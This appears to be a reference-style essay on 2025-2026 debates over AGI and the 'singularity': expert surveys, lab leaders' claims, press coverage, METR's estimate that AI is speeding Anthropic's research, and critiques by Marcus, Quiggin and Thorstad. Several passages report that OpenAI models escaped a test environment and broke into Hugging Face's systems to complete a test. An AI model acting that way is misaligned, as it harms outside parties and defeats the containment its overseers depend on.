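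In March 2025 an AAAI panel published *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, which included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. In the survey, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. Respondents could hold this view and still expect human-level AI from other methods. The report had a chapter on AGI, whereas in 2009 an AAAI panel had discussed whether to reassure the public about such ideas.

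Progress since then has gone against the majority's expectations, though it hasn't refuted them. In the spring of 2026, Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over text models was settled and "it is going to go to AGI". He later told Stratechery that Astra was OpenAI's first model trained on more than 100,000 graphics chips. He also said that staff had carefully written guides showing earlier models how to do various jobs, and that many of these guides now made Astra perform worse because it generalised better without them. If the same holds elsewhere, it supports the view that bigger models need less human engineering.

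But Astra tested more than scaling, because developers had also added long training by trial and error, access to software, and the note-taking that Brockman praised. A respondent who said in 2025 that "current approaches" wouldn't be enough might count these additions as part of those approaches or as what was missing from them. People also disagree about whether Astra is AGI, so the survey can't settle who was right.

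In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) about a more exact milestone. This was AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

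These dates look very late beside Huang's declaration, but they refer to a different milestone. A system that beat excellent accountants, programmers and translators but not excellent negotiators would miss it, yet might easily pass OpenAI's test, which requires only most valuable work. The panel also answered before Astra's release and the autumn's results in mathematics. The next round of forecasts may well be different, since one chatbot moved them so far in 2023.

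### Is AGI a sales pitch?

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think that the whole discussion is a mistake. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), and in an essay of the same year called "The Myth of AGI", they argue roughly as follows:

1. "Artificial intelligence" is a marketing term that covers many unrelated technologies.
2. A language model produces likely sequences of words. Readers supply the meaning, as they do when they see a face in a cloud.
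3. Nobody has a sound definition of AGI, so nobody can show that a company is or isn't close to it.
4. The claim that it is close helps companies to raise money, and to excuse low-paid data work, the use of other people's writing and the building of enormous data centres.
5. Warnings about extinction serve the same companies, because they make the product sound powerful and draw regulators away from harms that already exist.

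The third and fourth steps fit the events of September 2026 rather well. Two executives announced that something had arrived without having defined it, and both their companies stood to gain.

People who stand to gain from a claim can still be right, though. People on all sides of the debate also make accusations of self-interest, as Fisher and Severini's examples show. Bender and Hanna are hostile to AI, but the investor Marc Andreessen, who is very enthusiastic about it, has accused some of the people who warn about it of wanting regulations that would shut out competitors.

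The lack of an agreed definition isn't fatal either, because anyone can test whether a system completes eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, even if "AGI" as a slogan can't be tested. The second step has held up worst. A proof that passes a computer's check is correct however little the language model understands, and whether or not a reader supplies any meaning. The same is true of a program that runs.

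The fifth step is partly a claim about attention, and counts of news coverage offer some evidence on it. In Allaham and colleagues' global sample, seven times as many articles reported societal harms as existential ones, and more than four times as many reported legal and rights-related harms. Warnings of extinction therefore did not crowd present harms out of the news. They may have done so more among officials, since Guterres singled out these warnings, but nobody has counted that.

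### A dispute about how technology changes history

Two political scientists, Fisher and Severini, divide participants in the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can do so. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil regard the change as inevitable, and weak ones such as Bostrom regard it as likely. Weak skeptics predict a different course of progress, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone should make predictions so far ahead.

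In Fisher and Severini's account, no amount of technical knowledge about present AI can settle the matter, because the two camps disagree about whether a non-biological machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and what path technology follows over the long run. On the last point they describe three possible worlds, according to whether innovations appear faster than the bottlenecks that hold progress back:

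- In a stagnating world, bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations.
- In a steady world, the two keep pace.
- In a singularity world, each innovation makes the next one cheaper, and innovations pull ahead.

Economists have estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the same amount of research then yields half as much progress. To keep progress steady, the world has to increase its research effort by about 5.5% a year. It has done this by training more researchers, which can't continue forever. If AI can add research effort faster than 5.5% a year, and that effort is as useful as a person's, progress will speed up. But if most of the delay comes from clinical trials, building permits and factories, extra research effort won't help much.

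Brockman, the engineer who announced the "AGI era", illustrates the paper's argument better than any example in it. He told Stratechery that progress looks exponential from a distance and like a series of separate shifts close up. He attributed this view to Kurzweil, who had described history the same way in 2001.

Fisher and Severini overstate their case when they write that these questions aren't open to scientific proof. Whether a machine is "really" intelligent may never have an answer, but Turing proposed his test so that people could avoid that question, and whether a machine can do a particular job is easy to observe. Since they wrote in January 2025, outside evaluators have begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, and their third world depends on that speedup. Their argument about what happens next is stronger, because a government can't learn from a benchmark how quickly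 hospitals, courts and building firms will change.

They also warn that belief in AGI can help bring it about. If enough powerful companies and governments think a rival will build it, each has a reason to build it first. OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way about Google in 2015.

### "Super Intelligence" in Washington

American officials took up the subject slowly. In 2024 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress that people in policy circles often treated AGI as science fiction or "a marketing ploy", while scientists and engineers at the big companies pursued it as "an entirely serious goal". Fisher and Severini quote her testimony.

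An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). On the same day, President Trump and several AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so the new term covers everything the old one did. For example, it presumably covers a program that flags suspicious tax returns, if that program counted as AI before.

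No federal agency owns a superintelligence as Bostrom defines the term. The order removes the distinction between narrow and general systems from official vocabulary while companies are arguing over which kind their products are. It will also make news coverage harder to study by keyword search, because an article about "super intelligence" may now be about either machines that could overthrow humanity or software at the Department of Agriculture.

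Surveys suggest that people outside the AI industry largely agree with insiders about what AI can do now but disagree about where it is going. In August 2026 Anthropic polled its own staff and a sample of American adults, and it published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap* (2026). The two groups largely agreed on AI's existing abilities, but 91% of the staff who replied expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the American adults.

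Anthropic's staff know about unreleased models, and many own shares in the company, which gives them a reason for optimism. Neither fact fully explains the pattern. If the difference came mainly from knowledge of the technology, the groups should also have disagreed about its present abilities. They disagreed instead about the next four years, much as Fisher and Severini would expect.

Researchers have begun to study where the public's expectations of AGI come from. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the influence of news with that of entertainment. Such a study would have been hard to run in 2011, because most people who watched Watson win its quiz had never heard of AGI.

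## Laboratory leaders say the singularity has begun, 2025 to 2026

In 2012 the Singularity Institute's staff worried that the word "singularity" made researchers stop reading, and early in 2013 the Institute changed its name. By 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were publicly using the word to describe what their own industry was doing. They meant different things by it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made conflicting statements about whether the singularity had happened.

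### Altman's "gentle" singularity

On 4 January 2025, Altman posted a half-joking six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side." He said it could refer to either the theory that people live in a computer simulation or the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment in a "takeoff" happens. Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, so the second reading concerns an intelligence explosion.

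By the summer Altman had decided that the singularity had begun. His blog essay of 10 June, *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

Altman's essay borrows from all three schools of thought about the singularity. The image of an "event horizon" is Vinge's, and the mechanism is mostly Good's, with some economics added. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter commentary, describes several feedback loops running at once, in which AI improves research, research produces better AI and robots, and these build the infrastructure for more powerful AI. But Altman also called technological progress "one smooth curve", which is Kurzweil's view.

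Vinge's horizon is the point beyond which nobody can forecast, but Altman forecast systems with original insights for 2026 and useful robots for 2027. He seems to have used "horizon" to mean a point of no return, which is a fair use of the physics but a much weaker claim than Vinge's.

### From Musk's post to Altman's "eve"

In January 2026 Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, wrote on X, "We have entered the Singularity." He was replying to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who said he had finished more personal coding projects over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years. Holz's experience is a sign that programming has become faster, which is at most evidence of accelerating change.

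On 19 May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind closed Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, after more than two hours of product announcements. "We're at the foothills of the singularity," he said, according to Albergotti (2026) in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. A few hours later, Hassabis told Albergotti that his team had "debated it back and forth" and that he wanted to be authentic about his views on AGI. He said he interprets the singularity to mean "the era that we're in".

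This redefines "singularity" as an era that people are already in. The claim that it has begun is then true by definition, but it no longer implies self-improving machines or an unpredictable future. It also fits poorly with "foothills", which suggests that the singularity is still ahead.

Hassabis gave a second reason for the phrase in Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, saying he had used terms that were "a little bit provocative" to make governments and economists prepare. He still expected AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029, and described the present as "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents made engineers much more productive. His description there of the approach to an intelligence explosion fits "foothills" much better than his own definition does.

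Altman went further in July. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as saying "We're now, like, in the singularity" in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July. He said it was the moment he and his colleagues used to discuss over lunch "in a very not-serious way". Days earlier, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them complete the test.

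Musk joined in that same week, writing that AI was "already superhuman at many things" and that "We are in the Singularity," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Being superhuman at many things isn't enough to count as a singularity under any of the three schools. It describes how well machines perform, not whether they are improving one another.

On 6 December the venture capital firm a16z released a podcast in which Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". An eve comes before the event, so this contradicts what he said in July. (His 2025 essay is easier to reconcile with it, because anything falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before it reaches the singularity.)

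He had also become less optimistic. In July he expected the singularity to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". In December, Sanders reports, he was not very confident that a laboratory could "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement without something going wrong for people. He wanted governments to limit how much more intelligent than people AI could become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future".

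That limit amounts to staying outside Vinge's event horizon. Altman didn't think it had to be permanent, because he expected people to get smarter. Vinge had expected competition between countries and companies to defeat any such restriction.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential" to "the singularity", according to Axios. His phrase suggests the steady growth shown in Kurzweil's charts. But Anthropic also said that its model Claude was already helping to build more powerful AI and might soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. That claim is at least as close to Good's argument as the claims of the leaders who used the word "singularity".

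### How the press reported the claims

A company leader's remark was enough for a story, as Hawking's had been in 2014. Reporters did usually explain the word, but they explained it differently:

| Report | What the singularity is | Views from outside the AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, Semafor, May 2026 | Hassabis's own definition, the present era | None |
| ABC News, July 2026 | AI that can improve itself, bringing rapid progress that may be hard to control | None |
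| Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, July 2026 | AI that surpasses humans, with Kurzweil's and Altman's versions compared | One named sceptic |
| Axios, August 2026 | The moment when machines start to accelerate their own evolution | None |
| Sanders, Newsweek, December 2026 | AI advancing too fast for human control and comprehension | Unnamed researchers, in one sentence |

These are a few prominent reports, not a sample of all coverage. Sanders also told readers that the singularity has no agreed threshold or set date, which was probably the most useful thing a reporter could add. Axios included a "reality check" about how slowly companies and governments adapt, but the person it quoted was a Google executive.

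The sceptic in Fortune was Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group. He says in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that escaping the test environment would be one part of a singularity, and that the other would be an AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself. The Hugging Face models had pursued a task that people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's test is a sensible way to judge whether a machine has become independent, but none of the three schools requires independence, and even a perfectly obedient machine could design a better one.

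A South African technology site asked two local experts whether the singularity had begun. According to the summary of *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026), they agreed on the test but disagreed on whether it had been met.

The vocabulary had already caused confusion in 2025. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took Altman's event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. That is a reasonable guess at what Altman meant, but Vinge used the metaphor to describe unpredictability, and self-improvement is Good's mechanism. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compared many of Altman's statements to "a teenager's first sci-fi novel" and reported that nearly 600,000 people had read his essay.

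### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Unlike the word "singularity", the speed of AI research is something that outsiders can try to measure. Three documents from the autumn of 2026 gave different answers, partly because they measured different things:

| Document | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's report, October | Growth of its internal capability index with the earlier trend | No significant speed-up |
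| METR's assessment of Anthropic, November | Growth of a benchmark index since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025 | About twice as fast |
| Anthropic's filing, November | Observed or expected progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much | Threshold met, on expected progress |

METR had by far the best access of any outsider. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work for eleven weeks. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

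The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The original index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. With a = 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. One point more capability brings the score to 73%, and another brings it to 88%. The percentage gains shrink as a model approaches full marks, but the index can keep rising steadily, since harder benchmarks take over.

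METR found that Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. After weighing the other evidence, METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, the company would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Lorica notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

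A doubled pace is the start of an intelligence explosion only if it compounds, and METR's figures are also consistent with AI having given research a single large boost that didn't repeat. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (AP, in Scripps News, 2026) accurately summarised the finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks.

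Cotra explains that Anthropic's own threshold requires the company to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that the cause must plausibly be automated research. This is stricter than METR's comparison because it concerns overall progress rather than progress on well-specified tasks, but looser because expected progress can also count.

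In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report in August described AI as having made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, the company called it "plausible" that the speed-up exceeded two, although it thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

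In early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on observations of current ones. Investors may like to hear that progress is accelerating, but a company can get into legal trouble for misleading them in an S-1, so the statement, though still a forecast, deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast.

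Google DeepMind's October report, which Decrypt covered under the headline "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet", found that the laboratory's capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

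The 88% figure measures independence rather than speed. An engineer who steers every change might still finish three times as many of them. More code also doesn't automatically mean faster research. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project needs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, an overall speed-up of only about 1.8 times. A reader discussing an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, described the same effect from experience. AI let people test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

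Google and Anthropic may also be in different positions. They use different indexes and models. Google reported its own finding, whereas METR is an outside organization, and Anthropic redacted METR's best evidence. Nobody outside the companies can compare the two sets of data directly.

Google's account changed at the end of November, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over the daily running of the laboratory from Hassabis in August, called recursive self-improvement a significant factor in its recent gains and quicker releases. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, defines the term as techniques by which AI systems help improve later versions of themselves. That definition is broad enough to include the coding agents that Hassabis called "soft self-improvement." A laboratory can also release models more often without improving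 them any faster. Kavukcuoglu and the October report can therefore both be right, but only if "recursive self-improvement" means something much weaker than the runaway process in Good's argument.

### Marcus: which singularity?

Gary Marcus answered Altman and Musk in August 2026. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains about journalism that treats "CEO said a thing" as news. Musk had been saying this one for years, and as far as Marcus knew none of the speakers had defined the word. So Marcus tried several definitions:

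1. *Technology grows beyond human control.* People can still switch AI off. A person at OpenAI started the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and a physical firewall or ordinary safeguards would have prevented it.
2. *People merge with machines through brain implants.* This is Kurzweil's version, and it hasn't happened.
3. *Nobody can see into the future any more.* Marcus didn't think this had happened either.
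4. *Machines far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.* This is how Good defined an ultraintelligent machine. Of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, Marcus thought current AI could do two at most.

He also pointed to employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. He didn't rule out superintelligence, but thought it most likely wouldn't arrive this decade. He wrote that Hassabis's term, "foothills", was "safer".

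Marcus is right that the speakers were vague, although Hassabis had offered an unhelpful definition in May. The best reply to Marcus concerns his fourth test. In Good's argument, an ultraintelligent machine sets off the intelligence explosion, but far less capable machines can already help design their successors. Someone can therefore say that the takeoff has started without claiming that a machine can write a prizewinning novel. The test refutes the claim that "we are in the singularity" in Good's sense, but it is little evidence against the claim that "the takeoff has started".

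The rehiring is weak evidence for the same reason, since AI could speed up a laboratory long before it could replace an insurance company's staff. Marcus also wrote before GPT-6 Astra, the autumn's computer-checked proofs and METR's assessment. AI now looks much more likely to manage at least one of his ten tasks, turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

### Quiggin: will anybody pay for it?

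On 19 October the economist John Quiggin reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil under the new title *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). He writes that a current debate about AI and economic growth had reminded him of an analysis he had already sketched. He used AI "in its role as improved Google" to find it, and was surprised that it was 21 years old. The subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, as something always 20 years away.

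His argument is still the knife-edge of 2005, which depends on the elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly people respond to a lower price. If the price of computing falls by a factor of k and the elasticity is ε, total spending changes by a factor of

k^(ε − 1).

Spending therefore grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Quiggin thinks the elasticity for computing has stayed near 1 for decades.

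Quiggin posted the review again on 29 November, this time applying it to the data-centre boom. He wrote that if superintelligent agents become real, AI will grow so fast that it takes over the economy. Otherwise, it may transform a few fields such as coding and mathematics and leave most others unchanged, in which case investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible", citing a chart that showed spending on AI tokens levelling off, but added that "no one can tell for sure".

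The elasticity is hard to measure. When John Q (2012) first reposted the piece as *Singularity review repost*, a commenter named JW Mason pointed out that the value of America's stock of computers rose by only 3% between 2001 and 2011, while the official quantity index rose by 133%. Statisticians were counting a faster machine as more than one machine. If they count each new computer as two old ones, the price halves and the quantity doubles by definition, so the elasticity comes out near 1 regardless of what buyers want. AI has the same problem, because a thousand words from a 2026 model aren't the same product as a thousand words from a 2023 model.

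Quiggin's argument is good on investors and economic growth but weaker on when superhuman AI will arrive, because the elasticity of demand depends on what AI can do. Demand might run out quickly for a program that drafts emails but not for one that could do any office job. Quiggin accepts this when he says that superintelligent agents would take over the economy, so he needs a reason other than elasticity to expect them to be decades away. Elasticity could still delay them, because if spending stalls, laboratories will have less computing power for the research that is supposed to produce them.

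### Thorstad: can the growth last?

The most thorough case against an intelligence explosion predates most of these statements. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may reach roughly human intelligence. He disputes only the claim that they will then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

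He points out how much growth this requires. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In one of Bostrom's models, by contrast, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

1. Claims this extraordinary need extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find, as fish do once the easy ones are gone. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs, after inflation. In the 2000s it led to less than one.
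3. One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the whole runs only ten times faster.
4. Physical limits intervene. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. Exponentially more computing has brought only steady gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

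Thorstad also objects to Chalmers's example of Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person led to the computer. He argues that the example comes from the start of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, and that a single case can't show how a trend will continue. He also says Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Thorstad accepts many of Bostrom's examples, such as a copied brain that programmers quickly make more efficient, but sees no reason to think such gains would continue for long.

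Several of the five reasons have decent answers. The second slows an explosion but stops it only if ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds research effort. Thorstad himself cites an estimate that research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips went through about 21 doublings in that time, so each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the last. If each doubling of AI's ability also doubled the useful research it could do, research effort would easily outpace that growth in difficulty. But improving AI may get harder more quickly than improving chips did, and doubling AI's ability may not double its useful research when experiments still need scarce computers.

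The fifth reason depends on the choice of scale. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means the stronger player should score about ten times as much as the weaker one. A program that gains 400 rating points every few years therefore multiplies its odds by about ten each time, so its progress looks less modest. The same reply works badly for weather forecasts, where each improvement only adds a day of warning.

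In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and he thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) says that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about such an explosion, and doubts that it should be. In September he had published a guest essay arguing that no explosion was imminent, by Ramez Naam, the novelist who was tired of the word "singularity" a decade earlier.

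METR's finding about bottlenecks, as Lorica reports it, covers the next year. Thorstad's argument is about growth sustained over many rounds of improvement, and he never denied that research can speed up for a while. A year of faster progress at one laboratory is, like Turing's computer, a single data point, and it doesn't show that growth will continue.
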